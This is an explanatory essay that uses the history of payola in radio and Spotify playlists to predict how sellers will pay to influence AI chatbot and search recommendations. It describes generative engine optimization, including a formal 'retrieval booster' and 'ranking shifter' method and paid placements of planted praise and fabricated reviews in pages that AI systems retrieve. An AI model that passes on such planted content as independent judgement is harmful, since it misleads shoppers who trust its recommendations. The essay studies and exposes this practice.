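# Paying for placement: what payola in music streaming predicts about how sellers will influence AI recommendations

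## What payola is and how AI systems choose what to recommend

Payola is undisclosed payment, in money or in kind, for promoting a song or product on a list or programme whose audience believes the selections are honest. The word combines "pay" and "Victrola", an early record player, and for much of the twentieth century it meant a record company secretly paying a radio disc jockey. The practice has since moved to playlists on streaming services such as Spotify. Sellers now have a similar opportunity with AI recommenders, meaning any AI chatbot, AI search feature or shopping agent that names or ranks products, services or sources for a user. People ask these systems what to buy, and sellers want their own products recommended.

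Record companies and music publishers have paid others to select their music for more than a century, and for much of that time regulators have tried to make them disclose the payments. The more closely the way AI systems choose what to recommend resembles the way music is selected, the better this history should predict how sellers will try to influence AI recommendations.

### Paying for airplay

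Music sellers have more reason to make this kind of payment than sellers of most goods. In *Pay-to-Playlist*, a legal study that draws on interviews with a dozen music industry insiders, Buccafusco and García (2022) point out that an advertisement for dish soap can describe the soap, but advertising a song mostly means playing it. Music sellers therefore court people who play music to crowds. In the late 1800s, sheet music publishers tipped the pianists in Woolworth stores. Later they employed "pluggers" to persuade bandleaders to play their songs, and a bandleader might receive a generous fee for "arranging" a song or a share of its royalties. In 1917 the larger publishers formed an association that threatened members with a $5,000 fine for paying performers, but the payments continued.

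By the middle of the twentieth century, disc jockeys had become the gatekeepers who decided what audiences heard. Those at small stations might take in $25 to $50 a week from record companies, and those in big cities could collect several times their salaries. Most of this was legal because the Communications Act of 1934 required stations to announce only the payments they received themselves, and this money went to the disc jockeys.

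The payola scandal began in November 1959, when a House subcommittee investigating rigged television quiz shows heard from Max Hess, a department store owner in Allentown, Pennsylvania, who had paid for favourable mentions of his store on air. *Radio's Payola Scandal* (Balasubramanian, 2023) recounts that the subcommittee soon found record companies doing much the same. Hearings on payola opened on 8 February 1960, with nearly 20 witnesses under subpoena, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting. Some disc jockeys admitted taking money but denied selling airplay. David Maynard of WBZ in Boston had received more than $6,800 over three years, which he said was for promoting records at dances. Joseph Finan, formerly of KYW in Cleveland, said companies had paid him to listen to their records because no disc jockey had time to hear everything that arrived. Earl Kintner, chairman of the Federal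 Trade Commission, told the hearings that secrecy mattered because listeners wrongly believed that merit or popularity had decided what they heard.

Concern for listeners was only part of the motive for the campaign against payola. Buccafusco and García describe how established publishers and labels blamed payola for the rise of rock and roll and rhythm and blues, much of it by Black artists on small labels. Many of those labels preferred payola because a local disc jockey was cheaper to reach than a station owner.

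Record companies in the United States may legally pay for airplay if the payment is disclosed. The U.S. Congress' *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* (1960) require a station to announce, at the time of the broadcast, any matter for which it has "directly or indirectly" received money, services or other valuable consideration. The law added a second duty to catch payments to employees, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) explains on its website. Anyone who pays to have a record aired, and anyone who takes the payment, must disclose it in advance so that the station can tell its listeners. Failure to do so carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The FCC's *Covert Manipulation of Radio Airplay Based on Artist Participation* (2025) repeats both duties in a warning to stations that reward artists with airplay for playing free at station events.

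Scholars disagree about whether the 1960 rule worked. Balasubramanian reports that the number of payola cases fell considerably and that only a few documented incidents followed. But people now had good reason to hide payola, so documented incidents are a poor measure of how common it was. Buccafusco and García describe payola pausing and then resuming by a different method. From about 1979, the labels relied on independent promoters, contractors who cultivated station staff and helped distance the labels from liability. An FCC ruling that year helped them by holding that "social exchanges between friends are not 'payola.'" Each promoter claimed exclusive access to certain stations, and a handful of them, known as the Network, came to control the trade.

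In the 1980s, labels also began paying stations to report falsely that they had played a song. These "paper adds" counted toward the national charts, which relied on stations' reports. A label could pay small-town stations, which charged less, to move a song up the charts, and its higher position could then attract big-city stations.

Promoters were still passing on payments twenty years later. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, settled with Sony BMG for $10 million in July 2005. His findings, reprinted in Hits Daily Double's *Sony BMG Admits Wrongdoing Agrees to Pay $10 Million Fine*, listed vacation packages for programmers, contest prizes, help with stations' running costs, and middlemen who acted as "conduits for illegal payments". Warner was the second to settle, for $5 million, according to Herzog's *Warner Music to Pay $5M in Payola Settlement* for WNYC. Universal agreed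 to pay $12 million in May 2006. It did not admit guilt but acknowledged the role of employees and independent promoters acting on its behalf, according to CBS News' *Payola Probe Settled For $12 Million*.

By October 2006 EMI had settled too, and Spitzer had moved on to the broadcasters. The New York Attorney General's *CBS Radio Settles Payola Allegations* (2006) shows how routine selling airplay had become. Managers at three Rochester stations required regular memos or spreadsheets on what each song added to the playlist had earned the station. One station added singles by Nick Lachey and Smashmouth in exchange for airline trips to give away as contest prizes. A music director also sold labels blocks of advertising time and filled them with portions of songs to improve the songs' chart positions. This worked because the services that monitor radio detect paid plays the same way as any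 others.

### Three kinds of playlist

Three kinds of playlist now share the disc jockey's role on streaming services. Most of the evidence concerns Spotify, where Buccafusco and García distinguish editorial, algorithmic and independent playlists.

Spotify's own staff choose the songs on its editorial playlists. The best known, Today's Top Hits, had about 27 million followers when the two scholars wrote. Artists can submit unreleased songs to the editors for free, and the major labels also meet with them regularly. Algorithmic playlists, such as Discover Weekly, have no editor to persuade because software fills them separately for each listener. Spotify says the software considers, among other things, what the person plays and when, what they add to their own playlists, and what people with similar tastes listen to.

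Independent playlists are those made by anyone other than Spotify. Any user can create one, and a few have hundreds of thousands of followers. The major record labels also run their own. Spotify controls how easily people find these playlists, though it doesn't choose the songs on them. According to *Playlists and the datafication of music formatting*, streaming platforms heavily promote their own playlists over those that users and other outsiders compile. In research that Buccafusco and García cite, all of the top 25 playlists on Spotify were Spotify's own.

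So Spotify controls what goes on the big playlists and outsiders control what goes on the small ones, but activity on one list can affect what appears on another. On some playlists, editors choose a pool of songs and software picks and orders them for each listener. Spotify's *Humans + Machines*, an engineering post about these hybrids, says that listening, skipping and saving all help to train the recommendation engine. The company also tells artists that fans who add a song to a playlist are telling Spotify "what to recommend". Each of these measurements is a popularity signal, which a ranking system treats as evidence that people like something, and independent playlists produce many of them.

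Lance Allen, an acoustic guitarist in Nashville, wanted a place on a playlist called Peaceful Guitar, so he looked up which user-made playlists its artists appeared on, found the curators on social media, and spent an hour a day writing to them. "To get on the big playlists," he explained, "you really have to target the little playlists." Allen doesn't describe paying anyone, but people who pay can use the same route. Several of Buccafusco and García's interviewees said that streams from independent playlists raise a song's chances of reaching the editorial ones. The interviewees are marketing professionals describing a proprietary system from outside, so their statements are good evidence of what the trade believes but weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

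### How an AI recommender answers "what should I buy?"

Many shoppers already ask AI what to buy. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks of commercial influence over AI answers, cites a Salesforce survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39% of whom use AI for finding products and related tasks. Suppose one of them asks for the best office chair.

An AI system's recommendation may come partly or entirely from what its large language model learned in training. A developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well which words come next. In the process, the model absorbs associations, such as which chair brands turn up near the words "lumbar support" and which turn up near complaints. These associations are very hard to trace back to a particular page. They also leave out anything newer than the training text, such as this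 month's prices or a recently launched chair.

Often it does not have to, because the system around it can search. This step is retrieval, the fetching of web pages or product listings before the model writes anything. Wen and colleagues describe it in two passes over an index that a search engine has already built:

- A fast pass, for instance by keyword, cuts the whole index down to a manageable set of candidates.
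- A finer pass scores each candidate for relevance. The system turns the question and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for meaning, and computes how close the two vectors lie, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them. The *k* highest-scoring documents go to the model, where *k* is a number the system's designers set.

A page that misses the top *k* has no direct effect on this answer, however good the chair.

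The model now has a handful of texts that probably disagree, from which it produces a short, ordered list of names. Wen and colleagues note that a user can type questions and read answers but cannot inspect the retrieval, ranking or generation in between. This outline comes from published research on search and retrieval, not from the internal documents of OpenAI or Google, so a given product may well work differently.

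The shopper receives a few paragraphs of advice, perhaps with links. Search results have a visible order and marked advertisements, whereas a written answer can put a manufacturer's claim and a tester's finding in the same sentence. Wen and colleagues compared the two formats for "best skincare products for moisture". Google's top results were mostly labelled advertisements and premium brands, while the language model discussed ingredients and hydration and suggested different products. This single query illustrates the difference in format but provides little evidence of how often the recommendations differ.

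### Generative engine optimization

Website owners have long used search engine optimization, which means tailoring pages to the signals search engines use to rank results, such as keywords and links. Its successor, generative engine optimization (GEO), means changing or publishing content so that AI recommenders mention, cite or favour a seller.

Wen and colleagues split the seller's task into two parts, matching the steps above. First, the system has to fetch the seller's text. They call the words that achieve this a retrieval booster, *b*. The seller chooses them to maximise the average of Sim(*q*, *b*), the similarity between the text and a question *q*, over all the ways people might phrase the question, within a length limit. A chair maker might write separate passages on back pain, long working days and small flats. Second, once the system has fetched the text, other words have to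 change the answer. These are the ranking shifter, *c*, which the seller chooses to maximise *U*, the gain in the product's rank or exposure, given all the documents supplied to the model. The seller can put both on its own website or spread them over outside platforms that AI systems often cite.

An honest shop would do much of this anyway, such as listing the chair's dimensions, weight limit, price and warranty in plain text and answering buyers' questions. Some of the earliest academic work on GEO, by Aggarwal and colleagues, tested the effect of adding statistics, citations and specialist terms to a page, and nobody should object to that if the statistics are true. Wen and colleagues accept that GEO for a merchant's products is "not inherently harmful". They say benign and malicious practitioners solve the same optimization problem but observe different constraints. Fabricated reviews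 are at the malicious extreme, though they may use exactly the same technique as an honest product page.

GEO and payola therefore only partly overlap. A manufacturer that improves its own product page is like a band that submits its song to Spotify's editors through the free form, because everyone can see who is speaking and why. It becomes payola when the seller pays someone whose judgement looks independent and the payment is hidden from both the AI system and its user.

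### Five predictions from the music record

If payola is a general response to gatekeepers and not unique to the record business, sellers who want to appear in AI answers will probably repeat it in five ways.

1. **If the gatekeeper will not sell places, money goes to third parties whose choices its system uses.** Spotify insists that "no one can pay to be added" to an editorial playlist, and Fortune (2018) reported that artists who wanted guaranteed placement turned to independent curators instead. One pitching company, Playlist Push, had signed up more than 300 of them within about a year and required each playlist to have at least 400 followers. The equivalent for AI would be payment to the review sites, forums and publishers whose pages the systems retrieve. The prediction fails if sellers find that their own websites do the job.

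2. **The system counts bought exposure as ordinary popularity.** Radio monitors could not tell a bought play from a free one, and the charts took paper adds at face value. An AI recommender has no play count, so the thing to look for is whether paid mentions across several pages move a product up the answer as unpaid ones would.

3. **Brokers appear who sell packages and guarantees.** Radio had its independent promoters. Streaming had SpotLister, which two college students founded and which charged clients between $1,000 and $5,000 until Spotify cut off its access, according to Digital Trends' *Spotify begins cracking down on third-party playlist services*. Guarantees are the telling part, since they promise a result that the gatekeeper says nobody can buy. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* warns artists that anyone who offers guaranteed placement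 for money is breaking the company's terms.

4. **The gatekeeper later sells preference itself.** In 2020 Spotify announced Discovery Mode, which gives a song extra weight in some personalised listening if its owner accepts a lower royalty. Buccafusco and García call this reverse payola, because the supplier pays by earning less. An AI company could take its payment as an advertising fee, a commission or a discount. A clearly labelled advertisement beside the answer would not confirm the prediction; payment that changes which products the answer itself recommends would.

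5. **Disclosure duties miss payments that pass through third parties.** The wording of the 1960 law was not the weak point, since it covered money paid "directly or indirectly". But the law depended on a relay, in which payer and recipient told the station and the station told the audience, and everyone in the chain could gain by keeping quiet. An AI answer may lengthen the relay. A seller pays a reviewer, the reviewer publishes a page, a search index stores it, and a model owned by a company that knows nothing of the payment condenses it into a recommendation. Even if the reviewer disclosed the payment on the page, the notice still has to survive the condensing.

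## How a paid playlist place becomes counted popularity

To get a song onto playlists, an artist pays a broker, who pays people who run independent playlists, and some of them add the song. Spotify's software records whether their followers play, save or skip it, and if the figures are good, the song may get onto a larger playlist. Nobody needs to pay at that step. An editor who has never heard of the broker can choose the song in good faith because people are listening to it.

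Brokers publish their prices, and economists have estimated what a place on one of Spotify's big playlists does for a song. The evidence that places on small playlists lead to places on big ones is much weaker.

### What artists pay for

At first, artists bought places on playlists. Danny Garcia, a guitar player at New York University, started selling promotion with a friend in 2016, and the two took on 15 to 20 clients a month. They began by paying curators $5 to add a song, according to *Inside the booming black market for Spotify playlists*, Powell's March 2018 investigation for the Daily Dot. Curators soon realised what their playlists were worth. The curator of a playlist with 90,000 followers could charge $100 to $200 per song, and the curator of one with 500,000 could charge $2,000. Cody Patrick, who manages hip-hop artists in Atlanta, said some curators had offered him monthly retainers.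 Others charged different prices for the top ten, the middle of the list and a place anywhere on it.

Garcia and the friend then built SpotLister, a website whose software analysed a song and picked out suitable playlists. The artist paid to have the playlists' curators consider the song. Each curator had 72 hours to listen and write feedback, and received 24 cents of every dollar whether or not the song went on the playlist. "We're paying the playlister to review the track, not to actually add it," Garcia told Powell. Joseph Finan had made much the same defence in 1960, when he said that record companies paid him to listen.

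SpotLister claimed to reach 13,000 playlists after five months. Spotify shut it out that same March, but other brokers kept using the model. According to Buccafusco and García, Playlist Push pays curators up to $12 a song just to listen to it and consider it. One of its curators, TJ Jones, was a college student driving for Uber when a joke about his passengers' musical tastes won his playlists thousands of followers. *The Murky Business of Spotify 'Playlist Pitching'* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that Jones quit driving once he was earning $7 to $8 a review. He made $350 to $400 a week, which works out at about fifty songs.

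| When | What the artist bought | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | A place on a playlist with 90,000 followers | $100–$200 | Powell |
| 2018 | A SpotLister review for a playlist with 500 followers | $2 | Powell |
| 2018 | A SpotLister review for a playlist with 100,000 followers | $18 | Powell |
| 2018 | A Playlist Push campaign | From $150 | Jenkins |
| 2022 | A Playlist Push campaign | $300 to over $1,000, average about $450 | Buccafusco and García |

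Paying for a review may not differ much from paying for a place. At $18 a review, an artist whose songs are accepted 9% to 18% of the time spends an average of $100 to $200 per place, the same as buying one directly. Actual acceptance rates seem to be near the bottom of that range. Brian Hazard, who records as Color Theory, told Jenkins that Playlist Push sent one of his songs to 53 curators and five added it. Jason Grishkoff, who founded the rival service SubmitHub, put its overall rejection rate above 90%. So the review fee looks roughly like the price of a place multiplied by the chance of getting one. The fee also gives curators a reason to keep receiving songs, and Hazard suspected that some approved everything to earn as much as possible from reviews.

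Prices have hardly moved since. In 2025, Playlist Push's help page, Kim's *How much does a campaign cost?*, still gave an average of $450, with campaigns starting at $285. Dynamoi puts the top curator fee at $15, but this is weak evidence because Dynamoi is a vendor comparing its rivals. Artists may spend more than the price of one campaign on a song. Buccafusco and García's interviewees suggested budgeting $500 to $1,500 for independent playlists.

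The size of the whole market is much harder to estimate, because brokers advertise how many curators and followers they have, not what they earn. Playlist Push told Jenkins in August 2018 that it had run more than 1,200 campaigns in just over a year. Those campaigns would have brought in at least $180,000 at its starting price of $150, or about $540,000 at the later average of $450. Both figures are tiny next to the $11.4 billion that streaming earned the recording industry worldwide in 2019.

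Some of the promotional money goes to social media instead. Buccafusco and García describe how the rapper Flo Milli paid a TikTok user $200 in 2019 to dance to one of her songs. The video got more than 100,000 likes, and RCA Records signed her. The same year, the media company Flighthouse paid influencers to use the song "Sunday Best". By the end of the year the song had appeared in more than 763,000 TikTok videos, nearly all of which must have been made by unpaid users. The song's weekly audio streams rose from 2.1 million in late November to 11.5 million in late January. The practice continues. Gomez Sarmiento (2026) reports for NPR, in *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs*, that some influencers take money to promote music without telling their followers.

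### From small playlists to big ones

Royalties from the small playlists rarely cover the cost. Two Story Melody, a music promotion blog, tested a $537 campaign that produced 12,079 streams from three playlists. Spotify has reported paying between $6 and $8.40 per thousand streams, so those streams would earn $72 to $101. The artist had 31,000 streams in the month after the campaign, and the reviewer thinks the campaign caused nearly all of them. Royalties on all 31,000 would still be only $186 to $260.

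Buyers hope that a paid place will help a song move up to Spotify's own playlists. "We're basically just paying to fast-forward the algorithm," one marketing professional told Buccafusco and García. Marketers believe that Spotify's software adds songs to algorithmic playlists such as Discover Weekly based on signs such as a low skip rate or a high share of listeners who save the song. If the song does well there too, Spotify's editors may notice it.

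That last step is the interviewees' inference. Buccafusco and García say they "can only speculate" about the mechanism, and people who sell promotion have an interest in believing it works.

The most vivid case for paid placement is the electronic duo MaWayy. SpotLister got their song "Wrong" onto 19 playlists within days, and it collected 800,000 plays. Spotify's editors then added it to three of the service's biggest electronic playlists. Powell treats the plays as the reason. They may well have been, but we can't tell from one song what would have happened without the campaign, and a song that 19 curators accept may be one that editors would have liked anyway. Hazard, by contrast, saw little or no change in his streaming numbers, and a second campaign, which Playlist Push offered him after he complained, did less than he had hoped.

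Buying advertisements may have a similar effect. An interviewee who bought ads on Spotify told Buccafusco and García that few people clicked on them, but that the advertised song appeared on more algorithmic playlists each time. The interviewee's company kept buying the ads "for that very reason".

There is better evidence that Spotify tests songs before it promotes them. In *Platform Power Struggle*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024) found, using data from 2017 to 2020, that Spotify used its growing number of playlists to test songs and so discovered proportionately more music from independent labels. Tuma Basa, who ran hip-hop programming at Spotify, said its analytics showed the staff "if something is for real". So a song's performance on one playlist does seem to affect its chances of reaching another, but it is uncertain how much weight Spotify gives to plays on an outsider's playlist.

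If listening from a paid playlist counts toward a song's popularity, Spotify has no easy way to discount it. The broker can pay a curator to add the song, but the playlist's followers aren't paid to listen and can skip it. The artist therefore buys a chance to be heard, and someone who saves the song after hearing it there probably likes it. AI answers may lack this check, since a paid mention can influence a recommendation before any customer has tried the product.

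### What a place on a big playlist is worth

Editors choose songs they expect to do well, so the songs on a big playlist would have had more plays than most even if the playlist had no effect. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, therefore compared each song's daily streams just before and after it joined Today's Top Hits, which then had 18.5 million followers, and again when it left. The method assumes that a song's underlying popularity changes gradually, while its exposure changes overnight.

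Editors added Kane Brown's country song "What Ifs" to a playlist on 5 October 2017, and its daily streams in the United States rose by roughly 100,000. When they removed it on 2 November, its daily streams fell by about the same amount.

To combine countries of different sizes, Aguiar and Waldfogel expressed the effect as extra daily streams per million of a country's yearly streams. Joining the list added 3.346 and leaving it took away 2.757, so they used the average, 3.052. They then multiplied this by the average number of days a song stayed on the list, a small correction for songs that appeared more than once, and the worldwide total of streams in millions:

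3.052 × 74.4 × 1.004 × 85,047 ≈ 19.4 million extra streams

At $6 to $8.40 per thousand streams, a place on Today's Top Hits was worth between $116,397 and $162,956 in Spotify payments.

The estimate could be too high because songs were already gaining listeners before they joined, and other playlists often added them at about the same time. The fall in streams after removal supports the estimate, since a rising trend cannot explain it, though editors may also drop songs that listeners are getting tired of. Aguiar and Waldfogel limited these problems by comparing days very close to the change. But streams kept climbing for a couple of days after a song joined, so this comparison may have missed some of the benefit.

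Aguiar and Waldfogel needed a different method for New Music Friday, a set of national playlists that each present 50 new songs a week, because a song released that day has no earlier streams to compare. Editors in 26 countries often rank the same song differently, so they compared how it did in each country. Across all songs, those in first place were over 80 percentage points more likely than those in fiftieth place to reach that country's top 200. When they compared the same song across countries, the gap shrank to just under 50 points. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from editors' skill at spotting hits, but a large effect remained. First place on the American list added about 14 million streams.

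Songs stay on New Music Friday for only seven days, but the effect was still visible after 100 days. Early plays may have led to saves and further recommendations, or listeners may have remembered the song and looked for it again, so the result doesn't show how the algorithm works.

Extra plays on Spotify did not seem to bring extra sales elsewhere. Aguiar and Waldfogel followed 82 songs on the American iTunes download chart and found that the songs ranked lower after joining the playlist Today's Top Hits. Perhaps the people most likely to buy them had already done so. But the finding also suggests that many plays come from people who put on a playlist and let it run. Spotify counts these plays the same as plays by people who searched for the song.

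### Can a $450 campaign pay for itself?

If a place on Today's Top Hits is the only benefit, a campaign breaks even when the increase in the song's chance of getting that place, multiplied by the value of the place, equals what the artist paid. An average campaign costs $450 and the place is worth $116,000 to $163,000, so the campaign needs to raise the song's chance by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, or between 1 in 360 and 1 in 260.

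That is a high bar compared with the ordinary odds. Today's Top Hits has 50 places and a song keeps one for about 75 days, so roughly 245 songs pass through in a year. Spotify added 934,265 songs to its catalogue in 2017. An average new song therefore had about a 0.026% chance of getting a place, or one in 3,800, and a campaign would have to add ten to fifteen times that to meet the bar. Independent artists have even worse odds because major-label songs take most of the places.

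The sum is uncertain for other reasons too. The songs that Aguiar and Waldfogel measured were already among the 200 most-streamed in at least one country, and an unknown song might gain less from the same exposure. Spotify also pays whoever owns the recording, which may not be the artist who bought the campaign. On the other hand, an artist who misses Today's Top Hits may still get onto a smaller official playlist or, like Flo Milli, attract a record label.

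Buccafusco and García compare this kind of payola to a lottery. Tickets are cheap, nobody knows how many there are, and buying more improves the odds without guaranteeing anything. Buccafusco and García accept that the average return may be negative, as it is in most lotteries. People can therefore keep buying placements even when most campaigns lose money, as long as they occasionally hear about a song like "Wrong".

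### How false popularity becomes real

Listeners also use popularity to decide what to hear, so a false figure can influence people directly as well as through Spotify's software. In the best-known test, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) built a website where 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. According to Buccafusco and García, the first 750 people saw each song's true download count. Another 6,000 saw the ranking upside down, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular.

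For most songs, the false ranking came true over time. Songs that only seemed popular attracted more downloads, and those that only seemed unpopular attracted fewer. Buccafusco and García mention that the song people had liked most did very badly once it appeared at the bottom of the ranking. But Salganik and Watts found that the very best songs eventually recovered, so the market as a whole never settled into the false order.

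The recovery was partial. While the false ranking was in place, downloads matched the songs' appeal less closely, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall. These results suggest that a bought start can lift an ordinary song for a long time, though an excellent song can eventually overcome a bad start. Salganik and Watts call their results "partial and speculative".

In a later experiment, reported in *Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2020), participants bought songs with real money and had plenty of time to listen first. Star ratings, download counts and recommendations did not influence what they bought. The results probably differ because people rely less on other people's choices when they have time to listen and money at stake. Putting on a playlist while cooking is much closer to the free downloads in Salganik and Watts's experiment.

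Aguiar and Waldfogel measured the effect of a playlist place on real listening using Spotify's Global Top 50, which software fills, without an editor, with the most-streamed songs of a day or two earlier. They compared songs that just made the list with songs that just missed it. Near the cut-off, each song normally had a little under 2% fewer streams than the one above it, but the gap between the fiftieth and fifty-first songs was 6%. Being on the list therefore raised a song's plays by 4% to 5%, or about 59,000 a day and 3 million over an average stay.

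Those extra plays count towards the song's next ranking, so popularity produces slightly more popularity. An extra 5% can keep a song on the list when it would otherwise just miss out, but not if people have stopped playing it. Anyone who pays to push a song up a chart still depends mainly on listeners choosing to play it.

YouTube lets artists buy views openly. Through its TrueView programme, an artist can pay to run a music video as an advertisement before the video someone chose. If the viewer watches for long enough, YouTube adds a view to the song's total. Buccafusco and García note that these views help show the song's popularity to audiences, algorithms and tastemakers. Someone looking at the total cannot tell which views the artist paid for.

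### Paid places and bots

An artist can also buy plays that, unlike those described so far, no one hears. The services that sell them use bots, programs that imitate listeners. One such service, Streamify, offered up to two million plays at a time. Powell recounts how two Vice reporters in Denmark invented a band called Cl1ckba1t, made a deliberately unlistenable song and paid $40 for 10,000 streams. The order was complete in ten days.

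Those streams cost $4 per thousand. At Spotify's reported rates, a thousand streams would earn $6 to $8.40, so the reporters could have profited from royalties alone if Spotify had paid them. In Two Story Melody's test, places on playlists with real listeners cost about $44 per thousand streams. A paid playlist place usually loses money on its direct plays and is worthwhile only if listeners respond to the song.

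A bot's play is fake because nobody listened, so software that looks for unnatural listening might catch it. When a person hears a song on a paid playlist, the play is real and only the reason for the song's presence is hidden, which leaves the software much less evidence. Powell points out that there is no easy way to tell which songs a curator was paid to consider and which the curator simply liked.

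Buyers often get a mix of real and fake listeners, because curators inflate their playlists' follower counts. Some curators buy followers, and others use a "followgate", which requires people to follow a playlist to get something, such as a free download. One of the five playlists that accepted Hazard's song went from 13,500 followers to 26,000 in two days, which he took as a sign of fake accounts. MaWayy also suspected that fake followers had inflated some of the larger playlists they appeared on. Brokers often charge by the number of followers, so artists can end up paying for fake ones.

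Grishkoff tried to solve this at SubmitHub by asking artists to upload Spotify's figures for how many plays each playlist had produced. With enough of these, he could estimate how many plays a playlist would deliver, whatever its follower count. In an example he gave Powell, a submission costs a dollar, the curator accepts 15% of songs, and an accepted song gets 4,000 plays worth about $15, so an artist would get back $2.25 on average for every dollar spent. Hazard's five acceptances hardly changed his streaming numbers, which shows how much that calculation depends on the playlist having real listeners.

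## What sellers buy when they pay to appear in AI answers

A company that wants AI recommenders to suggest its products can pay an agency to publish articles about it, or pay for a mention on a page that AI systems already read. Most of the evidence on prices comes from the businesses that sell these services, whose price lists show what they offer but not whether it works.

### Agencies and article software

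Chinese agencies quickly moved into this business after the AI model DeepSeek became popular in early 2025. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?*, a translation of reporting by the business outlet 36Kr, describes a typical campaign. The client supplies company details and selling points, and the agency turns them into articles for web portals and local news sites. Agencies usually need 40 to 50 articles to get a result. AI systems often filter out an article that praises only one brand, so agencies put the client into a product comparison. They charge from several thousand yuan to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), usually per keyword or question. Yuan Yong, an agency marketing director, guessed that at least 500 firms were offering the service.

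According to Cheng (*In China, a new market is emerging to engineer AI's answers*), demand comes largely from e-commerce, consumer goods and financial services, where people buy soon after asking.

The business writer 古廿 (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, found much cheaper packages, priced from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) to several thousand yuan. Software helps explain the low prices. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes an exposé by the state broadcaster CCTV, in which an industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on an e-commerce site and entered the details of a smart bracelet he had made up. The program wrote more than a dozen promotional articles with user feedback and posted two of them through accounts prepared in advance.

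The best-known US account is a Wall Street Journal investigation from January 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), it centres on Evan Bailyn, whose agency First Page Sage works for fairly obscure companies that make things like industrial fittings and hot tubs. According to the Journal's description, reprinted in FloorDaily's *Businesses are paying for favorable mentions by chatbots*, the agency puts a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. If several company blogs call a hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica", that can be enough for ChatGPT to name it first when asked for the best hot tub for sciatica.

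If the clients lend their blogs in return for the same favour, they are paying one another in kind. A reader of one of these blogs has no reason to suspect that an agency placed the praise there.

Bailyn told the Journal that 44% of his clients' referral traffic now comes from AI systems. A year earlier, 90% came from Google. His clients are not typical, because they pay to appear in AI answers. Liu Xun, who runs the Chinese company Bocha AI, told 36Kr that AI search probably accounted for less than 5% of global traffic.

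### Paid places in lists, news sites and forums

Sellers have good reason to want to appear on other people's pages. In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, Kumar (2026) analysed 149,912 citations in AI answers for Ranqo, a company that sells tracking of such answers. Only 2.9% pointed to the website of the brand Ranqo was tracking. Ranked "best of" lists (listicles) received about 21%, more than any other format.

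Several companies now sell places in those lists. Stan Ventures offers five for $1,350, on sites that it says have at least 40 AI citations (*Listicle Inclusion Services Built for Agencies*). NicheRanker charges $260 for five places in "top 10" lists and describes them as "#1 Ranked" (*AI Visibility Brand Mentions*). Rank Prompt offers to add a brand to lists that AI systems already cite and to get it into Reddit threads. Its advertisement shows a mock-up of a Forbes Advisor ranking with "Your Brand" in first place and "Reviewed by our editorial team" under the headline. The mock-up shows what Rank Prompt thinks its customers want, but it is not evidence that Forbes sells such places.

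A broker's fee may or may not include a payment to the list's publisher. Airefs bills the two separately, charging $299 a month to find four to eight placement offers and adding the publisher's fee once the mention is live. There may also be an agency between the seller and the broker. Respona's *Top 15 Done-For-You AI Search Visibility Services* says that about 80% of Respona's customers are agencies reselling its placements.

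Some publishers sell links directly. Dupple's *Put your link on a page that AI search can read* offers a $550 link inside an existing article on the publisher's technology and business site. Publishers can tag a link as "sponsored" to tell search engines that someone paid for it. Dupple leaves this tag off customers' links until their paid term ends.

Linkby's *Out-perform Your Competitors on ChatGPT with Trusted Editorial on Premium Publishers* advertises articles that brands pay for by the click. A brand writes a brief, offers about $2 for each reader who clicks through to its site, and waits for publishers to accept. Linkby says that most publishers add a disclosure, and suggests including the words "our editors choose them independently" and a statement that the publication may earn a commission. The editors do control the text, but readers would not learn from this notice that the brand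 supplied the brief or that a higher price per click encourages publishers to accept it.

Large publishers also sell content meant to appear in AI answers. BCN, which sells advertising for three German publishing houses, produces listicles, reviews and comparisons for AI systems to read and places them across about 300 titles, including Elle and Chip. Its chief digital product officer said staff were learning "how to write for a bot" in Digiday's *How a German publisher JV is turning LLM visibility into a premium*. Future, which owns Tom's Guide and Marie Claire, sells a similar service. It told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that a campaign for Samsung had raised AI citations from Future's sites by 28% in three months. Both companies sell this as branded content, meaning advertising in the style of a publication, and a clear label would keep it from being payola.

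| What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese article campaign | Several thousand to 100,000 yuan | KrASIA |
| Places in 5 "best of" lists | $1,350 | Stan Ventures |
| Places in 20 "best of" lists | $4,250 | Stan Ventures |
| "#1 Ranked" places in 5 "top 10" lists | $260 | NicheRanker |
| One link in an existing article | $550 | Dupple |
| Articles in consumer publications | About $2 a click, up to a cap of $2,500–$10,000 per publisher | Linkby |

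These sales fit the prediction that sellers would pay third parties whose choices the gatekeeper's system uses. Prices are also similar to those in the playlist trade, since five list places from Stan Ventures cost about as much as three average Playlist Push campaigns.

### How much AI answers vary

An artist who buys tenth place on a playlist can open the playlist and check. A company that buys a place in a "best of" list can check the list too, but what it wants is a place in AI answers, which are harder to check because they vary from one user to the next, even for the same question.

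Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of the tracking company Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. The chance of getting the same list of brands twice was under 1 in 100, and the chance of getting it in the same order was closer to 1 in 1,000, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. But some brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers.

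In a larger test, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (*Ask Again*, 2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from two countries, 50 times each, to measure how often the top recommendation changed. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. Only a fifth of the prompts were about products, but the rate varied little by topic.

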